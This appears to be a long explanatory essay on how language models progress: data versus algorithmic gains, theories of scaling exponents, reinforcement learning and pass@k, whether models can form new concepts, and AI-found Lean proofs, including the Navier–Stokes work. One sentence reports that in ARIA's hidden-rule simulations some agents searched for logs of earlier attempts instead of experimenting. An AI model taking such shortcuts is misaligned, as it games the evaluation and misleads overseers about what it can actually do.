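"Algorithmic" progress also includes better data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the progress came from data, and an experiment now supports this at small scale. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel and Han took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor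 of 12, while six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb poor text along with good. Many recipe improvements also made very large runs possible, a benefit that small runs cannot measure.

| Source | Yearly saving in compute | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.6 times | Small models with public recipes and data |
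| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | LSTMs and later designs, as compute grows |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | Published models' success at predicting text |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times, with a range of 1 to 50 | The most capable models' benchmark scores |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | The cheapest models to match earlier scores |

Byrnes offers a check on these numbers. Andrej Karpathy's small public model nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests, but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in this 600-fold saving, learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5, and data for 8. Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is a factor of 100 in seven years, or a little under 2 a year, which fits the lower end of the table.

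Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that algorithmic efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times, when training after pretraining is included. Ho also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Better data and reinforcement learning can explain this, but scale-dependent advances cannot easily do so because their gains arrive only as compute grows.

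In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms. In their model, a slowdown in compute therefore slows algorithmic progress too, and better software alone cannot make up the difference. Their forecasts would be too pessimistic if researchers found more ways to improve data without much compute.

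### Why loss follows a power law

Researchers have measured the scaling exponents many times but do not agree on what determines them. Knowing what does would show whether changing the exponents requires different data or a different network.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways examples vary. A network with N parameters in effect divides the possible inputs into about N regions and fits a straight line in each. In d dimensions, the width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). The fit's error shrinks as the square of the width, and the loss shrinks as the square of the error, so reducible loss falls as N^(−4/d).

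This worked in artificial tasks where Sharma and Kaplan could set the dimension themselves, but it is hard to apply to real text. The corrected Chinchilla value of α, 0.348, implies 11 or 12 dimensions, which seems very few for everything people write. The 2020 scaling-law paper's exponent of 0.076, from a formula without a loss floor, implies 53. If the theory is right, a new method could raise the exponent only by representing text in a form with fewer dimensions.

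Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the most common. Suppose the k-th most common skill appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). A model that has learned the first n skills still incurs loss on the rest, and adding up their frequencies gives a loss proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, then α = a. Each skill also takes a certain number of examples to learn, and a larger dataset contains enough examples of rarer skills. The number of skills learned then grows as D^(1/(1+a)), which makes β = a/(1+a).

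The team tested this on small puzzles that appeared with different frequencies. The model learned each puzzle rather suddenly, but the average loss fell along a smooth power law. The theory also predicts that, for language models, β should be 0.26 if α is 0.348. DeepMind's published value of 0.28 fits this well, but the corrected value of 0.366 does not.

The skills theory is the most encouraging one for people who work on data, because developers can change how often each skill appears in the training data. If they could supply equally many examples of every skill, the number of skills learned would grow in proportion to D, and β would rise from 0.26 to 0.35. Halving the data penalty would then take 7 times as much text instead of 15 times as much. But nobody has a list of the skills, and examples of the rare ones are by definition hard to find.

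A third explanation, from Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore in 2025, is based on how the network represents features. A model represents features of a text, such as its being in French, as directions in an internal space. It has many more features than dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another, which researchers call superposition. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, and the loss from interference falls at the same rate. The number of parameters, N, grows roughly as the width, m, squared times the depth. If developers increase width and depth in proportion, N grows as m³, so the loss falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the measured 0.348, and in several families of open models the loss falls nearly as 1/m.

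On this account, better text would do little to improve the size exponent, but a design that added width with fewer extra parameters might help. If a model could grow wider without growing deeper, its parameter count would grow as m² and the exponent would be a half. However, depth allows more steps of computation, so a model that only grew wider would eventually run into a different limit.

The LSTM result seems to count against any theory in which the data alone sets the exponent, because both kinds of network were trained on the same text. However, the 2020 scaling-law paper found that LSTMs predict the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers do but fall behind on later ones, so LSTMs may be approaching a higher loss floor. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the same floor, 1.9, from both curves, and over a short range a higher floor is easy to mistake for a smaller exponent.

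The boldest claim about data is that choosing it well could make models improve faster than a power law. Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that a simple mathematical model of learning improves exponentially with the number of training examples if it trains only on the most informative ones. Their image classifiers also improved faster than the usual power law. It was best to keep hard examples when data was plentiful and easy ones when it was scarce. On ImageNet, a standard dataset of over a million labelled photographs, most existing ways of picking examples worked poorly, but the team's own method could discard about 20% of the pictures with little effect on accuracy.

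The exponential result requires the developer to discard a larger share of the examples as the collection grows. This saves the compute of training on uninformative examples, but it is a poor solution to a shortage of text because the developer must first have more examples to choose from.

Later tests on language have been less dramatic. In 2023, Max Marion and colleagues ranked web text by how well another model predicted it, and found that training on a selected 30% gave slightly better results than training on all of it. In 2024, Sachin Goyal and colleagues studied models that match pictures to captions and found that strict filtering works best in short training runs. In long runs, the model sees the few selected examples too often, and a larger, lower-quality collection works better. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another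 in efficiency. One newer dataset reportedly improved efficiency by a factor of ten. So far, choosing text well has mostly improved efficiency by a constant factor without changing the scaling law.

### What may still be missing

Several well-known researchers think language models lack something that neither scale nor steady refinement will provide. They disagree about what is missing, and the evidence for the candidates varies widely.

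The most direct response to a shortage of text is to learn more from existing text. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while the Olmo 3 models were trained on trillions of tokens. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples. Developers have mainly given them broader and better data. They lack a training method whose results keep improving when the text is fixed and only compute grows.

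Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford ran a good test of this in 2025, using only 200 million tokens but allowing unlimited compute. Repeating the text and enlarging the model eventually made the loss worse, because the model memorized the text. Penalizing large parameters about 30 times more strongly than usual helped, as did training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Together, these two changes matched the standard recipe with about a fifth of the text. A single model an eighth the size of the combined models, trained to imitate them, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging. A fivefold saving would supply most of the extra text needed to halve the loss once. But the experiment used about a hundred-thousandth of the text in a large modern run, and the team could only extrapolate to larger amounts.

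Synthetic data, which is text that models write for training, would increase the supply instead. Sutskever listed it among the possible successors to ordinary pretraining in the 2024 talk where he declared pretraining's end. Companies already use it widely, but Patel and Han consider it an open question whether it can enlarge a body of text without making the model worse. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to study this in 2025. Rewritten web text was no better than the original when used alone, but a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss five to ten times faster in the larger runs. Rewriting seems to help by making existing information easier to learn, not by adding information. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the wider objection that AI would need millions of examples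 of every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow rapid progress without stopping it.

Continual learning means a model keeps learning after its release. Current models can use notes and earlier messages, but their parameters normally stay fixed until the developer trains them again. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has named continual learning among the one or two breakthroughs that may still separate present systems from human-level AI. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further and regards language models as a dead end because they learn from what people wrote rather than from the results of their own actions.

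The main obstacle is that new training overwrites old knowledge. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in 2025 by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on questions it could answer before. Ordinary training cut its score by 89%. Their method gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only those most specific to the new facts. With this method, the model learned as much and its score fell by only 11%. But isolated facts are an easy case, and a researcher who spends a year on a problem also acquires judgement.

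Whether continual learning is necessary depends on the task. In the Navier–Stokes work, passing findings between groups of agents partly substituted for it over a few days. An agent that had to build on years of its own failed experiments would need more than these shared findings.

Reinforcement learning could also go further if developers had reliable rewards for work that is hard to check, such as a research plan or a new theory. David Silver and Sutton argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that rewards should come from measurable consequences in the world rather than a person's opinion of an answer. For much research, those consequences take years to appear, so developers still need a way to judge unfinished work.

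In November 2025, DeepSeek reported one of the more convincing attempts to extend reinforcement learning to proofs without a formal checker. It trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, using examples that experts had marked, and then rewarded a second model for writing proofs that got high grades. To stop the grader from inventing faults, DeepSeek also trained a model to check whether the reported faults were real. The resulting system, DeepSeekMath-V2, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. But mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether a proof is correct, which is not true of whether a research direction is promising.

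Sutskever's main complaint is about generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar cases. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models generalize dramatically worse than people, and described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it without becoming a good programmer.

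Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to found a company, attributes the limits to the training objective. He thinks a system should predict what will happen in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable detail, rather than predict every token or pixel. Meta tested this idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, though the tasks were simple.

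In 2026, models first trained to predict tokens solved major open problems in mathematics that experts had failed to solve. Their original training objective did not prevent this, which weakens the strongest versions of these arguments. Sutskever and LeCun could still be right that another method would generalize better from less data. To show this, researchers would need to train both kinds of model on the same text with the same compute, then test them on problems neither had seen.

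## Whether a trained language model can go beyond its training data

A model can solve an open problem using only existing concepts. A theory that explained scaling might need new ones, and several critics argue that language models cannot supply them, however many problems they solve.

### The recombination argument

The argument starts from the fact that pretraining rewards a model for matching human writing. A perfect predictor trained only on physics papers from before 1905 would continue an unfinished paper as a physicist of the time would have, perhaps with calculations about the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. It would assign a tiny probability to the claim that light needs no ether, about equal to the chance that a physicist of the time would have written it, and better imitation would not raise that probability. Such a model could combine old ideas in new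 ways, but nothing in its training would push it to replace them.

Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that generative AI has mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and is rapidly mastering deduction (working out what follows from assumptions), but has no mechanism for abduction (proposing a new explanation). The "jump" is Einstein's image for an intuitive leap from experience to axioms. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a hard case for the view that creativity amounts to compressing data well, because Einstein had so little data to compress. The main observation that Newton's theory failed to explain was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit.

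Other critics see different obstacles. According to the physicist Sean Carroll's summary on Preposterous Universe, François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles for testing abstract reasoning, holds that models have memorized many things and interpolate between them. Krishnan argues in *Epicycles All The Way Down* that a model finds a program that fits its data, but that program may not be the principle that produced the data. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions fairly well with circles upon circles, but adding more circles did not lead them to gravity. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, complains that developers test whether models can answer questions, not whether they can challenge what they have learned.

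Most of these claims are about training on text. Claims about the transformer itself, such as the one in New Savanna's *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025) that the architecture is why models can't learn, are harder to defend. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that large language models can represent a wide range of algorithms. If a physicist's way of inventing theories is an algorithm, a large enough transformer could probably carry it out with the right parameters, but it is not known whether training would find them. The objection to text is stronger, but it applies fully only to pretraining, because reinforcement learning rewards an answer for being right, whether or not anyone would have written it.

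In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Masley expects models to produce huge amounts of new knowledge by combining existing concepts, even though training may leave them unable to form radically new ones.

### Why models made so few connections

If Masley is right, models that have memorized so much should have been making discoveries for years. In a 2023 question reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked why models with nearly all human knowledge in memory had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice two things causing the same symptom and think of a cure.

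People have made discoveries by connecting published findings. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that fish oil makes blood less viscous and that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two facts came from separate groups of papers that did not cite each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial found some benefit.

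The economist Tyler Cowen first answered Patel with a quip that the models had made such connections, but nobody had asked for them. By February 2025 Cowen was less sure, and Patel reported having heard no good answer. Gwern, in *AI Daydreaming*, later suggested that models lack anything like a wandering mind, because they compute only when someone gives them a task. Gwern proposes having one model pick pairs of stored ideas in the background and look for links, while a second model discards the uninteresting ones. This would be expensive, because a million facts make 500 billion pairs and nearly all of them would yield nothing useful. Gwern thinks companies might accept the cost in order to produce training data for cheaper models.

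Models soon began to use their memory in mathematics. In August 2025, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* described models solving very hard problems by recalling an obscure theorem or working through a long brute-force answer. The essay called this the wrong way to do mathematics, since a proof is valuable largely for the insight it gives. But recalling an obscure theorem where it helps is close to what Patel had expected. The OpenAI proof about groups, which combined papers from 2016 and 2019, makes the kind of connection Patel had found missing.

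So the premise of Patel's question no longer holds in mathematics. This fits Gwern's explanation, since OpenAI has set models to search at length for proofs. But the models also became much stronger in the same period, so search cannot be the only cause. In medicine, where Patel's example comes from, a proposed connection still has to be tested in a trial.

### What a million attempts can do

Search also offers a reply to the recombination argument. Even if a model rarely produces the right idea, it can try very often. Suppose each attempt finds a valid new result with probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

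1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million and N is one million, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%, so the search has about a 63% chance of succeeding. Three million attempts would raise this to 95%.

The calculation assumes that somebody can recognize the success. A million attempts at these odds produce one valid result on average. A verifier that wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a thousand would also pass about a thousand failures, and experts would have to read them all to find the valid result. Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof of a correctly stated theorem, so mathematicians can search on this scale. Nobody has a comparable verifier for explanatory theories.

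A probability above zero is not enough either. Random typing could produce a particular 1,000-token proof, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would take around 10^5000 attempts. Even if the probability p that an attempt succeeds were one in a trillion, a search of a million attempts would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Critics who say that models cannot replace concepts are in effect saying that p is this small for new theories.

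The attempts are also not really independent, since the same parameters produce all of them. If they come in batches of a thousand that follow essentially the same approach, a million attempts amount to only a thousand independent ones, and the chance of success falls to 0.1%. A shared blind spot also lowers the chance of success. Suppose the model is equally likely to have the concept it needs, which makes p two in a million, or to lack it, which makes p zero. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of success drops from 63% to 43%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

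### How training raises the odds

Raising p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, from one in a million to one in ten thousand saves as much compute as running every attempt with a hundredth of the compute. Reinforcement learning can do this without teaching the model any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. If a proof has 60 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes about 1.5 proofs in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it completes nearly 5 in a hundred. Given a few hundred attempts, the model would almost certainly fail at the first rate and succeed at the second, even though it could already do every step.

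The difficulty is getting started. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight, and a verifier gives each a reward r of 0 or 1. Training then strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the chance of success per attempt is p = one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 contains a success. The problems that most require a new idea therefore provide almost no training signal.

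Developers can get around this by giving credit for partial success, starting with easier problems, or showing the model a few solutions. They can also keep training the model during the search, as TTT-Discover does, so that better early attempts make later ones more likely to succeed. This works only if the verifier scores promising failures higher than hopeless ones.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

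Researchers have argued since April 2025 about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models were clearly better at k = 1, but the base models, which had not had this training, caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

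Lucky guesses do not explain the result. The team read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. The result also held in programming, where guessing almost never passes the tests. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the team checked this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made correct answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did widen the set of problems it could solve.

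*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) supports the view that base models have unused ability. Its method draws answers from the base model without any further training, favouring those to which the model assigns high probability. It roughly matched reinforcement learning on single attempts.

But a fall in pass@k does not prove that the model learned nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable in as many attempts. The losses come from training on problems the model can already solve. If it solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so more training on that problem cannot improve pass@256 but concentrates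 the model's answers on the approach it already uses most. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the team trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the damage occurs on problems the base model rarely solves, and recommends keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) predicts that long training will reverse the early losses as the model turns to less likely but promising options. Chen and colleagues saw no such recovery in twenty passes.

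The clearest evidence of a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles based on a 2010 computer game, so no model could have seen solutions in it. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. It learned nothing from training with an all-or-nothing reward. The team then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This helped a little, but progress soon levelled off. When they continued training that model with the all-or-nothing reward, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%. The original model's chance of solving a puzzle may not have been exactly zero, but it would have needed a very long search to match this result.

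Other experiments show similar, limited gains. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images failed all 512 attempts at mazes of five or more steps. After training, it could handle about six steps but still struggled at eight. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to answer questions where one search depends on the result of another. Given 64 attempts, the agent solved 77 of 100 questions before training and 81 after. It solved five new questions and failed one it had solved before, a difference that could easily be chance. Training it to imitate expert solutions to the same training questions instead lowered the score to 73, which somewhat strengthens the case for reinforcement learning.

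Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while their version raised it by 9.8. However, in each of three rounds, they first showed the model worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, so some of the new ability may have come from the teacher's solutions.

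*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers the best explanation of why the results differ. The researchers controlled everything their small models learned, pretraining them on arithmetic stories that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. Reinforcement learning on problems within that range improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by as much as 42%, and the gain extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations. Starting with problems that were much too hard did not help. The earlier study by Yue and colleagues mostly tested familiar mathematics and programming, where there was little room to gain.

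The models also needed some exposure to a subject during pretraining. Reinforcement learning could build on a type of story that made up at least 1% of the pretraining text, but it failed when the share was 0.1%. This agrees with *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes how much work laboratories put into gathering data and building practice environments for one kind of task after another.

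Most of these gains came from combining familiar steps into longer chains. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of joined problems became much better at chains of three, and the smallest model's accuracy rose from 40% to 69%. Models had more difficulty finding new strategies. In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman taught models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, models that knew both strategies chose the right one and reached at least 95% accuracy. A model that had learned only to work forwards levelled off at about 60% and never discovered how to work backwards. *OMEGA* (2025) found accuracy near zero in most settings on mathematics problems that required an unfamiliar strategy, and Sun and colleagues found that models had similar difficulty with bouncing-ball programs.

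This is fairly good evidence that small models do not readily invent strategies under current training, but weaker evidence about the best models. The models in these experiments had at most about 32 billion parameters, and the models that solved major open problems in 2026 had far more training of every kind.

### A model that stops at 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a more direct test of whether AI can create a theory. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system could invent the game of Go, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported a later, more exact version in February 2026, in which developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a model that succeeded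 to be artificial general intelligence.

Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity already existed in 1911. He had published special relativity in 1905 and had argued in 1907 that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. He still had to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the equations for it. A critic could call even that a combination of known physics and mathematics, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new concept.

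Existing models trained only on historical text are too weak for a serious attempt at Hassabis's test. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest such model its makers know of, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. That training took about 2 × 10^22 operations, a five-thousandth of a run of 10^26. Talkie is also unsuitable for the test because its text runs through 1930, when general relativity was already well known. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on later inventions instead, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation.

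In an easier first test, the researchers showed historical models a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new task. The models solved only tasks that took one simple line or a small change to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward, talkie, one of the models, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But a model that mostly copies the example with small changes might also find the answer in 100 attempts.

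Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie can give details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Its makers also used modern Claude models to judge its answers and help produce practice conversations, which added to the modern influence. The person asking the questions can introduce later knowledge too. Asking whether gravity might be a property of space supplies much of the idea, and anyone who picks the one good answer from a million is using today's physics to verify it.

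A model that passed without such help would refute the claim that training on old text can never lead to a new theory. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because the amount of old text limits how capable the model can be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, and a cutoff of 1911 would leave fewer. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would suit a model of 50 billion parameters and a training run of 3 × 10^23 operations, about 300 times fewer than 10^26.

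Other tests can use the strongest current models. Wolf suggests asking about a recent discovery that is missing from the training data. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, but a model may still recognize the idea. ARIA (2026), the British government's agency for ambitious research, puts agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules that they must discover by experiment. No textbook contains those rules, but in early runs some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. The designers also wrote the rules using concepts they already had, so an agent can succeed without inventing a concept new to people.

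## Finding proofs that a computer can check

Language models have produced most of their major new results in mathematics, partly because Lean makes it practical to search on a large scale.

### From a question to a checked proof

The search starts from a precise statement, which people usually supply. Nobody knows whether an open conjecture is true, so it makes sense to look for a proof and a disproof at the same time. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem gives four versions of it, labeled A to D. Proving A or B would show that a smooth flow always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others.

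Within a group, agents propose constructions and lemmas. A construction is an explicit object with the required properties, such as a particular fluid flow. A lemma is an intermediate statement that would help prove the main one. Agents can try to prove each other's lemmas, test them by running code, and look for relevant literature. Most approaches fail, and a message explaining why one failed can keep other agents from repeating it. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to put the most useful insights from each group into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received one of these prompts.

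The agents also worked on easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that such a fluid can break down with no outside force. OpenAI then gave this solution to the agents it moved to Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

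Most proofs have needed much less steering. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a single model tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. Most attempts used one standard prompt, which included an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

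The last step is to translate the proof into Lean. A written proof can hide a gap behind a phrase such as "it is easy to see", but Lean rejects any step that isn't fully justified. The agent must then repair the step or find another route. OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean's kernel is a small program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. The kernel could have a bug, or the code could include an extra assumption, but people can guard against these problems by running other checkers and listing the assumptions the proof uses.

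It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Some of Lean's conventions differ from those in textbooks. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. A formula copied from a paper can therefore mean something different in Lean, and Lean will accept a valid proof of that unintended statement.

A formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem could go wrong in an even simpler way, by leaving out a condition. Versions C and D allow an outside force to act on the fluid, but the force must be smooth. Without that condition, anyone could write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite, calculate the force that would produce it, and declare the problem solved, in a proof that might take only a page. Members of the Lean community's Zulip chat (2026) had a related worry in January, when someone claimed a Navier–Stokes proof based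 on a public formal version of the problem. One member remembered the collection containing that version as mostly AI-generated and full of errors.

Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking its proof. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally ran to 17 million lines, but people had to read only the theorem and the definitions behind it to know what it proved. They cannot do this if a company keeps the statement private. In October, OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Peter Woit complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that the announcement did not specify what "existence" meant.

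### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p = f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. OpenAI's paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, proves that for every viscosity ν > 0, there is a smooth force, zero outside a bounded region of space and time, and a flow that starts at rest, obeys these equations and becomes infinitely fast as t approaches 1. Before t = 1, the flow is smooth and stays inside a bounded region, and its kinetic energy never exceeds a fixed limit. This proves version C, and repeating the flow periodically in space proves version D.

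The flow is a vortex that spirals inward while shrinking into a thin column. Let τ be the time left before the breakdown, and h a fixed positive number below 1/100. The sizes change as follows:

- The radius shrinks as τ^(1/2).
- The height shrinks slightly more slowly, as τ^(1/2−h).
- The speed grows as τ^(−1/2−h).

The vortex's speed can become infinite without infinite energy, because the vortex shrinks as it speeds up. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the energy of the core falls as τ^(1/2−3h). When the remaining time drops by a factor of 10,000, the vortex becomes 100 times narrower and at least 100 times faster, but its energy falls by a factor of at least 75.

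The difficulty is keeping the outside force smooth. The vortex fits the equations well at its centre, but where it joins the calmer fluid around it, it would need a force that becomes infinite. The proof adds rings of rapidly varying pulses there. A tiny force starts each pulse, which grows by taking energy from the surrounding flow and then dies away through viscosity. While it lasts, each pulse carries momentum between parts of the fluid. The agents arranged the pulses so that this transport replaces the infinite part of the outside force, and further corrections remove what remains.

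In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI to prove a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. They used numerical calculations to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, describes this strategy and calls it one of the expected paths to the result.

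### Where the method came from

Buckmaster and Alpöge were already working on breakdown with a smooth force when OpenAI started. They had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations by August 22 and had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI launched its own effort after hearing rumours on September 1 that two prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results earlier than they had planned, about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its proof.

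Buckmaster found OpenAI's use of a smooth force suspicious. He said that almost nobody else was following that route, and that a model given only the problem would not arrive at it in a few days. He had put his drafts into Codex throughout the project, and says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. But he said he did not know whether the company had used his data and was not accusing anyone.

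OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it became public. It said in its announcement that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The company credits the pair with getting the first such result for the Euler equations with an outside force, and points out that its own result is for the equations without one.

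The smooth-force route by itself is weak evidence of copying, because versions C and D allow a force and OpenAI assigned agents to all four versions. The details of the two methods are more informative, and they show that the constructions share an important mechanism but use it differently. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed the approach that Buckmaster and Alpöge extended, repeatedly add small, rapidly varying waves to a flow. The flow amplifies each wave until that wave takes over and can amplify the next. According to Tao (2026), the waves have almost no effect on the larger flow beneath them. OpenAI's pulses also grow by drawing on a larger flow, but they are meant to act back on that flow and cancel the infinite force.

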